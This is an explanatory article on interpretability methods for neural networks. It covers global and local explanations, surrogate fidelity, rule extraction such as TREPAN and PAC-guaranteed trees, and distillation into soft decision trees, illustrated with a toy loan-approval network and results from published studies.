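# Global and Local Explanations of Neural Networks

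## What is the difference between a global and a local explanation?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Reading the weights rarely helps a person understand what the network does. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo et al., 2020) puts the count at 62 million for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and nobody can see from that many numbers why a photograph was labelled "cat". Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining networks, which they usually divide into global and local. A *global explanation* describes a network's behaviour on all inputs of interest, or what one of its parts does in general. A *local explanation* describes why the network gave the output it did on one particular input. For example, an auditor who wants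 to know how a bank's credit model treats applicants needs a global explanation, while a customer who wants to know why the bank turned her down needs a local one.

The terms "global" and "local" are well established. ISO/IEC (2025) uses them in a technical specification to classify methods for explaining finished models, and *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) makes the usual distinction between explaining individual predictions and explaining a model over the entire input space. But both words have other uses, and readers who don't know those uses will misread a fair part of the literature.

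### The network as a function

For most purposes, we can treat a trained network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_N) and returns a list of scores, one for each possible answer. Each input is a *feature*, such as a pixel, a word, or a column of a table.

A neural network passes numbers from input to output through *layers*, each made up of *units*. In the simplest kind of layer, unit j computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs xᵢ, zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to zⱼ, very often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the nonlinearity, the whole stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and there would be much less to explain. Networks for images mostly use convolutional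 layers, which slide a small grid of weights (a filter) across the picture and record the response at every position. The map of responses from one filter is a *channel*, and "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a single channel.

The raw scores at the end are *logits*. Most classifiers turn them into probabilities with the *softmax*, which raises e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Logits of 0.5 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38.

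The *gradient* of a score is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a cat photograph. If raising the red value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%, dividing the change in the score by the change in the red value gives a rough estimate of the slope for that pixel.

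### A loan network small enough to write out

Suppose a bank's network has three yes/no inputs: steady income (a), clean payment record (b) and collateral (c). It approves a loan when at least two are "yes". If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, a table of eight rows can show its decision for every combination of inputs.

| Steady income (a) | Clean record (b) | Collateral (c) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
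| 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

A single unit can do this if the logit for "approve" is a + b + c − 1.5 and the logit for "reject" is fixed at 0. The network then approves whenever a + b + c exceeds 1.5.

The applicant (1,1,0) has a steady income and a clean record but no collateral. She got the loan because of her income (a) and her record (b), which together guarantee approval whether c is 0 or 1. Neither is enough on its own. For example, an applicant with only a steady income is rejected. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls a minimal set of facts like this a sufficient reason, and notes that one decision can have several. The decision for applicant (1,1,1) has three, because any two of her "yes" values would have been enough.

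A global explanation must include enough inputs to determine the decision for every applicant. Income and payment record are not enough, because when a = 1 and b = 0 the decision depends on collateral. The other two pairs fail in the same way. The global explanation therefore needs all three inputs, in the sense that *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) makes precise, while the local explanation for (1,1,0) needed two.

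With three inputs this hardly matters, as anyone can remember "at least two out of three". With thirty yes/no inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows, but the reason for one applicant's approval might still involve only two or three inputs. Such a short reason explains little about other applicants. "She had a steady income and a clean record" is a complete reason for (1,1,0), but it doesn't show that (1,0,1) also gets a loan.

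### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

Some models need no separate explanation. A small decision tree, as Dasgupta and Frost (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, observe, is already a global explanation of every prediction it makes. Neural networks almost never come in that form, so most explanations of them are *post hoc*: someone makes the explanation after training, without changing the network. (Usage wobbles even here. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, notes that with local methods "post hoc" tends to mean "after the network has produced its output", and with global ones "after training".)

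A common post hoc approach is to train a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the network. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a definition that covers both kinds. Choose a region A of the input space. A surrogate T explains the network f on A if it meets two conditions:

- its error in imitating f on A is close to the lowest that any model of its type can reach;
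- its complexity, measured for instance by the number of rules or the depth of a tree, stays under a set limit.

T is a global explanation if A is the whole region on which the network is supposed to work, and a local one if A is a ball of some radius around one input. Without the limit on complexity, the network could count as a perfect explanation of itself, even though this would not help anyone understand it.

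*Fidelity* is the degree to which a surrogate's outputs agree with the network's. For the loan network, one possible surrogate is the rule "approve if a and b are both yes". The rule matches the network on all four cases around the applicant (1,1,0), which are her own case and the three that differ from it in one answer. Over the whole table it matches on only six of eight cases, because it wrongly rejects (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). The rule therefore has perfect local fidelity for this applicant but mediocre global fidelity. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the local surrogate method LIME, states more generally that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, and that features that matter overall may not matter in a given case, or vice versa.

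Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy, which is agreement with the true answers. Suppose that the people who repay are exactly those with a steady income and a clean record. Then the two-input rule is right about all eight kinds of applicant and the network about only six. The rule would be more accurate than the network, but it would still be a wrong account of what the network does. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* measures fidelity and accuracy separately in an experiment in which 54 people ranked recipes. The paper trains networks on individual people's rankings and learns readable rules from the networks' answers. It then scores the rules against the network for fidelity, and separately against what the person had said about their own tastes.

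*Faithfulness* is harder to establish. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the output depends on, rather than merely looking convincing. A surrogate can match the network's outputs without being faithful. If every applicant with collateral also owned a house, a surrogate that used home ownership in place of collateral would match the network's output for all of them, but it would name an input that the network never receives. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, has much the same requirement, called "explanation accuracy", that explanations correctly reflect the process that generated the output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, however, treats fidelity and faithfulness together and finds that even the formal measures differ in what they count as a failure. Some penalise an explanation for missing an important feature, others for flagging an unimportant one,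 and some for both.

### What people mean by "global"

In the strictest sense, a global explanation is a readable copy of the whole function. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes a global explanation as complete and valid for any instance. The rule "Approve if at least two are yes" meets that standard. The standard is hard to meet for a network of realistic size, and *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) notes that global methods commonly relax it and try to understand the model one module at a time.

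Some global explanations describe a single internal unit. The standard example is activation maximisation, which searches for the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. The result is global in the sense that it describes the unit in general, not its response to one photograph. It still falls far short of explaining the whole network, which may have many thousands of other units. In *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022) judge that activation maximisation can give insight into training and generalisation, but does not lend itself to explaining individual predictions.

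"Global" can also refer to a summary statistic over many inputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) uses the word this way, for methods that identify the most influential features across a whole dataset. In the loan network, we can count, for each input, how many of the eight applicants would get a different decision if only that answer flipped. The count is four each for income, payment record and collateral, so the three inputs matter equally. This is useful to know, but the counts don't determine the network's rule. A network that approves everyone whose three answers are not all the same would have the same counts, even though it rejects the applicant with three yeses.

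### What people mean by "local"

Most local explanations take the form of an *attribution*, a score for each feature that says how much it contributed to one output. For an image, one can draw the scores as a heat map over the pixels, called a *saliency map*. The meaning of "contributed" depends on the comparison used to compute the score, and methods differ in this comparison even though their maps look similar.

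One option is to look at infinitesimal changes to the input, which is what the gradient measures. At (1,1,0) the slope of the loan network's "approve" logit is 1 for each of the three inputs, including the collateral that the applicant doesn't have. (With yes/no inputs this is a slightly odd thing to ask. Nobody has one per cent more collateral.)

A local explanation can describe how a model behaves in a neighbourhood of some size around one input, as a local surrogate does. For example, if we flip a loan applicant's answers a, b and c one at a time, the applicant loses the loan when a or b changes but keeps it when c changes.

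A third method compares the input with a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as a grey or black image or an applicant with three noes. Switching a or b from 1 to its baseline value of 0 lowers the logit by 1. Collateral is already at its baseline, so its contribution is 0, although its gradient is 1. Both values are correct.

In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the two comparisons rank a pair of investments in opposite orders. A model predicts total capital as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ from the two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should pick the second investment. Now let x₁ be $100,000 and x₂ be $1,000. Measured against a baseline of zero, the first investment contributed $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for that last figure, evidently a slip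 given its own total.) *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that the distinction between the two comparisons disappears for linear models. This is right in the sense that multiplying the slope by the input gives the contribution, but which investment ranks higher still depends on the question being asked.

Ancona and colleagues call the slopes "local attribution" and the comparison with a baseline "global attribution", although both are local under the ordinary definition because both concern one input to one network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts their usage and warns that it differs from another one in circulation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* seems to offer the clearest solution, which is to separate the size of the change a method makes to an input from whether the method explains one prediction or the whole model. A method that blanks out half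 an image can therefore still be local if it explains a single prediction.

### Methods that straddle the line

Even with agreed definitions, some methods are hard to classify as local or global. Zhang and colleagues see a gradual transition from local to global, with "semi-local" methods in between that explain a group of similar inputs together. Søgaard reviewed ten published taxonomies and found that six methods appeared in more than one. Four of the six got conflicting labels, on the local–global axis or on whether they were post hoc.

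Concept activation methods use a set of example images to find a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a human concept such as "striped", and then measure how much a given prediction depends on that direction. The direction is general but the measurement concerns one image, so these methods have both a global and a local part. Søgaard proposes a stricter test, by which a method is global if and only if it fits some parameters to a sample of data. Concept activation methods are global by this test because they fit the direction to a representative set of examples. The test is harder to apply to LIME, which Søgaard counts as local. LIME also fits parameters, the coefficients of a small linear model, but it fits them to altered copies of a single input.

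LIME is also hard to classify because one can run it on thousands of inputs and average the results. At least one of the ten taxonomies lists it as both local and global. Søgaard objects that the results of any local method can be averaged, so the distinction would be empty if averaging were enough to make a method global. It seems more useful to label the result than the method. LIME's coefficients for one applicant are a local explanation, and their average over all of a bank's applicants is a global explanation in the form of a summary statistic.

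## Can a trained network be rewritten as rules?

The loan network has a one-line global explanation: approve if at least two of the three answers are yes. Since the late 1980s, researchers have looked for ways to derive such rules from trained networks automatically, which they call *rule extraction*. The output is a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, which are interchangeable because each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is an if-then rule.

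In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted rule-extraction methods into three families by how far they look inside the network, and most later writers keep these families, including Iqbal (2011) in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*. *Decompositional* methods work out a rule for each unit from its weights or activations and then chain the rules together. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the pairs, so they work on any kind of model, an advantage that *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) points out. *Eclectic* methods use both the network's internals and its input-output pairs.

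### Reading rules off the weights

The single unit in the loan network has weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1.5. To turn it into rules, we look for sets of inputs that put the total above the threshold whatever the other inputs are. One input isn't enough, since 1 is less than 1.5, but any pair is, since its weights add up to 2. All three together also pass, but the pairs already cover that case. The three rules are therefore to approve if a and b, if a and c, or if b and c, which combine into one *m-of-n* rule: approve if at least 2 of {a, b, c}.

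Three plain rules are easy to read, but the number grows quickly. If the bank asked ten questions and approved anyone with at least five yeses, it would need 252 plain rules, one for each way of choosing five questions out of ten. With twenty questions and ten yeses it would need 184,756, and with thirty questions and fifteen yeses about 155 million, while the m-of-n version would still be one line. The search also gets slower, because each extra input doubles the number of sets to try.

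In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) applied a capped version of the search to two problems from molecular biology. It still produced about 300 rules for each problem, and many of these were fragments of m-of-n rules. In one small example, four if-then rules can be written as one, "3 of {B, C, D, not E}", which requires at least three of the four conditions to hold. Their method, MofN, searches for such rules directly.

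Suppose training left the loan unit with weights of 1.1, 0.95 and 0.9 on the three answers, and 0.05 on a fourth input, whether the applicant applied on a weekday. MofN first groups weights that are close together and replaces each with the group's average, here about 0.98 for the three answers. It then drops any group that can't affect whether the unit switches on. Here it drops the weekday input, because adding 0.05 never lifts a sum past 1.5. Next, MofN retrains the thresholds with the weights fixed, since averaging may have changed the unit's behaviour. If the threshold stays near 1.5, the remaining condition is 0.98 × (number of yeses) > 1.5, which simplifies to 2 of {a, b, c}.

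The method relies on two conditions that these networks met better than most do. Every unit must be almost fully on or almost fully off, so that one can treat it as true or false. The hidden units must also have meanings. They did here because Towell and Shavlik had built each network from an existing set of rules, and training mostly preserved the units' meanings. Hidden units in an ordinary network aren't assigned meanings in advance. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), adds that when a network spreads its information over many units, individual units typically don't represent clear logical entities.

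Many later methods fit a small decision tree to each unit's recorded behaviour instead of reading its weights. The tree gives rules for when the unit is on, based on the layer below. The method then substitutes one layer's rules into the next until only the inputs remain. Two well-known methods of this type, DeepRED and REM-D, have exponential running times, according to *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021).

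HERETIC, which Iqbal classes as eclectic, also grows a tree for every unit and combines the trees by substitution, then shortens the result with a program that simplifies logical formulas. On seven small benchmark datasets, its rules agreed with the network on at least 98% of cases. However, HERETIC requires units that are nearly on or off, so it trains the network with an unusually steep activation function. This makes it of little use for a network somebody else has already trained.

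### TREPAN

The best-known pedagogical method ignores the weights altogether. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a network. It uses the network as an *oracle*, a source that returns a class for any input. The first step is to run the training examples through the network and replace their true labels with the network's outputs. (TREPAN uses only the final class, whereas distillation methods often use the full probabilities, known as soft targets.)

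In an ordinary tree-growing algorithm, every split divides the examples among the branches, so the lowest splits may rest on a handful of cases. TREPAN can generate more examples by collecting the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to a node, drawing random feature values that satisfy them, and having the network label the results. It then uses these examples to help choose the split at that node. At the node "steady income: yes", for instance, it would generate applicants with a steady income and random values for all other features. In the experiments, every split was based on at least 1,000 examples, counting both real and artificial ones.

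TREPAN models each feature's distribution separately, so some of its artificial examples may combine values that never occur together, such as an applicant who has no job but a long record of employment with one firm. The network's outputs for these examples still affect the tree.

The splits can be m-of-n tests. TREPAN finds the best single-feature test, then tries to improve it by adding one condition at a time and either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It scores candidates by gain ratio, a standard measure of how cleanly a test separates the classes. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common, the search might start from "a", with a gain ratio of 0.19, move to "2 of {a, b}" at 0.38, and end at "2 of {a, b, c}" at 1, a perfect separation. The finished tree has one split, while a tree restricted to single-feature tests would need five.

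TREPAN also has to choose which node to expand next. It scores each node n by

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity covers only those inputs. The product is the share of all inputs on which the tree goes wrong at that node. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.04, while one with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.05. TREPAN expands the less-visited node first, because there is slightly more to gain there.

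TREPAN makes a node a leaf when it is very likely that nearly all the inputs reaching that node belong to one class. In the experiments, this meant a probability above 95% that the most common class made up at least 95% of those inputs. The tree stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

They tested TREPAN on four datasets: heart-disease diagnosis, votes in the US Congress, and two sets of DNA sequences. The DNA tasks were to recognise promoters (stretches where the reading of a gene begins) and regions that code for proteins. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a tree from the data without a network.

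| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 splits | TREPAN splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer splits, and far fewer for protein coding. Counting splits slightly understates the size of TREPAN's trees, since one m-of-n split can contain many conditions. TREPAN's protein-coding tree still has fewer conditions than C4.5's (36 versus 155), but its trees for the other three datasets have more.

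Fidelity ran from 85.7% to 95.9%. At the lower end, the tree and the network classify one promoter example in seven differently, which is a lot for a model meant to describe the network. These networks also had only one hidden layer, with at most 40 units. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), who surveyed combinations of trees and networks, judge that a rule-based model of this sort can hardly approximate a deep network.

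### Why not train a tree on the data?

If the aim is a readable model, training a network first seems unnecessary. Iqbal makes this objection to TREPAN, which trains a decision tree on a network, arguing that it is hard enough to train a tree on data without using a network that is itself not fully accurate. *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022) gives the usual answer, that a well-trained network has smoothed out irregularities in the data, so a tree learns better from it than from the raw examples. The evidence is mixed, since TREPAN beat C4.5 on all four of its inventors' datasets, but C4.5 was more accurate on five of the seven in Iqbal's experiments.

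Training a network first and then extracting rules from it helps most clearly on problems where the usual tree algorithms fail. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, used two artificial datasets with ten input features each. In the XOR dataset, the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two features rounds to 1, and the other eight features are irrelevant. In Modified-XOR, the label depends on three features and is 1 if an odd number of them round to 1. Both are hard for a tree that picks one feature at a time, because no single feature helps predict the label on its own.

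The system works backwards from the output. It records the network's activations on the training data and fits a decision tree that predicts the output from the last hidden layer. Each condition in this tree, such as "unit 0 is at most −0.37", becomes a new yes/no target, which the system explains in terms of the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. The resulting rules form an answer set program, a type of logic program in which a rule may also apply because some condition can't be derived. For a toy network with two binary inputs, the rules correctly give class 0 if the inputs are equal and class 1 otherwise.

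| Dataset | Networks | Extracted rules | Tree trained on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 95.1–96.3% | 92.6–94.0% | 84.4% |
| Modified-XOR | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% | 52.3% |

On Modified-XOR, the tree trained on the data is right only slightly more than half the time, while the rules extracted from the network are right more than 80% of the time. The rules also showed that few hidden units mattered. Accuracy did not fall when Trieu and Son cut the hidden layer from 128 units to 10.

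These figures are weaker evidence than they look that the rules describe the network. Trieu and Son's measure of fidelity only compares the two accuracies, and two models that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on 20% of cases. The program also grows in proportion to the network, and they concede that it could be challenging to read.

For someone who wants to explain a network, though, the objection seems to rest on the wrong measure. If the bank's network had learned to penalise people who apply on weekdays, a tree fitted to the network's outputs might show this, but a tree fitted to past repayments would not.

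### Checking the rules against the network

Johansson and colleagues describe a trade-off between the families. Pedagogical extraction works on any model but comes with no guarantee of fidelity, while methods that use the network's interior can produce exact rules, at the price of possibly very complex ones. (They can, but needn't. MofN's averaging already gives up exactness.)

One remedy for pedagogical trees is to estimate fidelity (how often the tree matches the network) separately for each leaf, using data held back from training. In one case, a network with 91,456 parameters used ten chemical descriptors to predict whether a molecule inhibits a certain human metabolic enzyme. The network was right 76.4% of the time and the tree 71.8%. Each leaf has an estimated range for its fidelity, so a chemist can rely on the tree where that range is high and narrow and disregard it elsewhere.

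A guarantee for the tree as a whole is also possible. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, derive one from the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. One first chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement ε and a tolerated risk δ. Suppose a tree makes at most k mistakes in imitating the network on m randomly drawn inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its fidelity on inputs from the same source is at least 1 − ε, provided that m is at least k/ε and

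m ≥ (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k.

Here |H| is the number of trees the algorithm could have chosen. With more candidates, it is more likely that one of them fits the sample by luck, so the sample has to be larger. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of 124 for a tree with 3 splits and no mistakes, and 546 for a tree with 18 splits and up to 15 mistakes.

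Ozaki and colleagues applied their algorithm, TREPAC, to four BERT-family language models, which fill in blanks in sentences. They tested whether each model would put "he" or "she" in the blank in sentences that followed one template, such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". The extracted trees depended mostly on occupation. "Nurse" leading to "she" accounted for half of the common rules, followed by "industrialist", "footballer" and "boxer" leading to "he".

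The result is easy to read, but the guarantee adds little in this case. The template allows only 360 different sentences, fewer than the largest samples in the study (which can contain repeats), so one could run all 360 through the model and count the disagreements. TREPAC should be more useful when there are millions of possible inputs. The trees also cover only one blank in one type of sentence, which is a small part of each model's behavior.

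A statistical guarantee allows exceptions, and proving that a rule has none is much harder. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks whose units replace negative numbers with zero, whether the rule is a plain if-then rule or an m-of-n rule. A counterexample is quick to check once found, but confirming that none exists may take exponentially long.

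The proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Checking the rule "the output always stays below 1" then means proving that the formula can't be satisfied, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. Other kinds of model can be hard to check too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that even deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given ensemble of trees is NP-hard.

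These are worst-case results, and particular rules can still be provable for particular networks. Thrun verified extracted rules in 1995, although Wurm believes that nobody had tried to before Wurm's own work. To test a rule of the form "if the inputs lie in this box, the class is *safe*", Thrun assumes that the inputs lie in the box and the class is *unsafe*, then works out the range of possible activations for each unit. If the ranges contradict each other, no such input exists and the rule always holds.

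Thrun applied this to a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm, where *unsafe* meant that the arm would hit the table. Some of the proved rules were very general. One covered 17.1% of all arm positions with only two conditions on the joint angles. But the rules quickly became narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The first 10 rules covered 30.2% of positions, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered only 84.4%. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description", and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for arbitrary networks.

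Wurm proves a stricter limit for networks that output a number instead of a class. A finite set of if-then or m-of-n rules can specify the exact output for every input only if the output is constant. Such rules can give a range for the output, but they can't express that it rises steadily with an input such as income.

### When the inputs are pixels

All these rules use conditions that people already understand, such as a steady income or the angle of a joint. For a photograph, the only inputs are pixel values. A rule like "if the red value of pixel (40, 112) is above 131 and the green value of pixel (87, 9) is below 60, then cat" could match the network perfectly without explaining anything. If the cat moved slightly to the left, the same pixels would show a different part of it. Li and colleagues therefore limit typical decision trees to tables and hand-made features.

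Text can be easier, because a word is a readable feature. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extracts rules from networks that classify items in a graph, such as documents linked by citations. The rules' conditions have the form "this word matters in a document one link away". The method needed up to 83.8% fewer rules than LogicXGNN, an earlier method that uses the network's internal activations. However, the networks studied are unusually simple, with no nonlinearity between layers.

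For images, researchers have mostly tried to take the terms for the rules from inside the network. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) turns a hidden unit into a yes/no condition by asking whether its activation exceeds a threshold. Some of the conditions used for one class also hold for images of other classes. NeSyViT, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), replaces the final layer of a vision transformer with one trained to produce clean on/off concepts. Vision transformers spread information across the whole image, which makes separate concepts harder to find than in convolutional networks. One of NeSyViT's rules classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. Because a beach would also meet this condition, the rule makes sense only as part of an ordered list, in which earlier rules can deal with other scenes.

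We still need to find out what an internal condition refers to. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang et al., 2025) does this by experiment, without retraining the network. For a given image, it ranks the features in the last layer by how much each adds to the winning class's logit, then keeps the fewest top-ranked features that reproduce the prediction. The median number kept is between one and seven, depending on the network. It then blurs parts of the image until a feature drops below its threshold. If blurring a dog's ears causes this, the feature depended on the ears.

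In one test, 465 people studied such explanations and then predicted the network's output on new images. They did better with VisionLogic than with two established concept-based methods in all three tasks, and the difference was significant in two. So the vocabulary is somewhat useful, even though people have to infer the words from highlighted patches.

It may not always be possible to infer a word for an internal feature. Geng and colleagues found one feature in a network that helped explain predictions in 534 of the 1,000 image classes, and they acknowledge that such a feature may stand for different things in different classes. The rules also start only at the last layer, so they connect internal features to a class but don't explain how the network computes those features from the pixels.

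## What does distilling a network into a simpler model explain?

*Distillation* trains a second model, the *student*, to reproduce the output probabilities of the original network, the *teacher*. TREPAN, by contrast, learns only from the network's predicted class for each input.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to run large models, not to explain them.

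### Why probabilities carry more than labels

The loan network gives an applicant with three noes a 0.18 probability of approval, and an applicant with one yes 0.38. Suppose the student is trained on only these four kinds of applicant. All four have the label "reject", so a student trained on labels could learn to reject everyone. But a student that adds up weighted answers can match the network's probabilities only if its logit starts at −1.5 and rises by 1 with each yes. It will then correctly approve applicants with two yeses, although its training data contained no approvals.

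Hinton and colleagues found something similar with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After they raised the constant term for "3", which was far too low, it recognised 98.6% of them. They chose the size of this correction on the test set, so the second figure is slightly inflated. The student could learn about 3s because the teacher's probabilities showed how much each image of another digit looked like a 3.

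These probabilities are often tiny. A teacher might give one image of a 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. The difference is informative, but numbers this small barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits zᵢ by a *temperature* T before applying the softmax:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

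At a temperature of 1, logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At a temperature of 5, they give about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The order is the same, but the second and third classes now have enough probability to influence the student. For the first of the two 2s, a temperature of 20 would make "3" half as probable as "2", and "7" about a third as probable.

The student trains at the same temperature as the teacher and then runs at T = 1. At very high temperatures, training amounts to matching the teacher's logits by least squares. At lower temperatures, training gives less weight to matching very negative logits, which may be mostly noise. Lower temperatures seem to help when the student is too small to copy everything. For students with only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models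 in a retail banking context* (2022) points out that the probabilities of a very confident teacher hardly differ from labels. Raising the temperature addresses this problem.

Distilling a network into a simpler model helps to explain the network only if people can understand the simpler model. Distillation does work well for compression. On MNIST, a network with two layers of 1,200 units made 67 test errors, and a smaller one with two layers of 800 units made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the larger one's probabilities, it made only 74. But the smaller network doesn't explain the larger one, because it still has about 1.3 million weights, compared with 2.4 million in the larger one.

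### The soft decision tree

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree as the student. A node in an ordinary tree tests a feature and sends the input left or right. In a *soft decision tree*, node i has a weight for every feature (together, its filter wᵢ) and a constant bᵢ, and it sends the input x to the right with probability

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)).

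Here x·wᵢ is the weighted sum of the features, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. One node is enough for the loan network. With three weights of 1 and a constant of −1.5, the applicant (1,1,0) goes right with probability 0.62 if β = 1, and 0.99 if β = 10. Because these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, training can adjust all the nodes together instead of choosing one split at a time.

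Each leaf ℓ has a fixed probability distribution Q^ℓ over the classes, which training also sets. The probability P^ℓ(x) of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the way there. If tₖ is the target probability for class k, the loss for one input is

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) · Σₖ tₖ log Q^ℓₖ.

(The paper prints a further logarithm around the whole sum, but the sum is negative, so it has no logarithm, and the paper's description in words matches the version here.) Each leaf's penalty is larger when it gives low probability to classes that are likely under the target, and the loss weights each penalty by the chance of reaching that leaf. For the applicant (1,1,0), with β = 1 and a target of 0.62 for "approve", suppose the right leaf gives "approve" 0.8 and the left leaf gives it 0.2. Their penalties are 0.75 and 1.08, and the chances of reaching them are 0.62 and 0.38, so the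 loss is 0.62 × 0.75 + 0.38 × 1.08 ≈ 0.88. Training can reduce this by sending the applicant to the right more often or by changing the leaves. Frosst and Hinton added a second penalty for nodes that send nearly everything one way, because training tended to get stuck with such nodes.

The tree predicts using only the leaf with the highest path probability. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but every explanation would then have to include every node in the tree.

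| Dataset | Teacher | Tree trained on the data | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Letter (capital letters, described by numbers) | 95.9% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| Connect4 (predicting the winner from the board) | not reported | 78.63% | 80.60% |

Distillation made the tree more accurate on all three datasets. On MNIST it closed about half of the accuracy gap between the tree and its teacher, but on Letter only about a sixth. The remaining gap limits how well the trees can describe their teachers. On Letter, the tree is 14.9 percentage points less accurate than its teacher, so the two must disagree on at least 14.9% of cases.

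Frosst and Hinton can accept this because they use the tree in place of the network, so they only need it to explain its own decisions. They say the tree copies the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way", so a path through the tree is not a record of how the network reached its answer.

The tree's own decisions are fairly easy to follow. The explanation for a digit is the eight filters along one path, which can be drawn as images. In a smaller MNIST tree, one of the lowest nodes separates 3s from 8s based on whether there is ink in the two places where the open ends of a 3 would join to make an 8. The first filter in the Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Reading the whole tree is much harder, because a full tree of depth eight has 255 filters with 784 weights each. The tree therefore gives a usable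 local explanation of each of its predictions but a rather poor global one.

### When is there a small tree to find?

Distillation into a tree can fail because no small tree matches the network, or because one exists but the algorithm can't find it. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies the second problem. It defines *PAC-distillation* with the same tolerances as PAC learning, ε for disagreement and δ for the risk of failure, but the algorithm gets the network itself, including its weights, as well as labeled examples.

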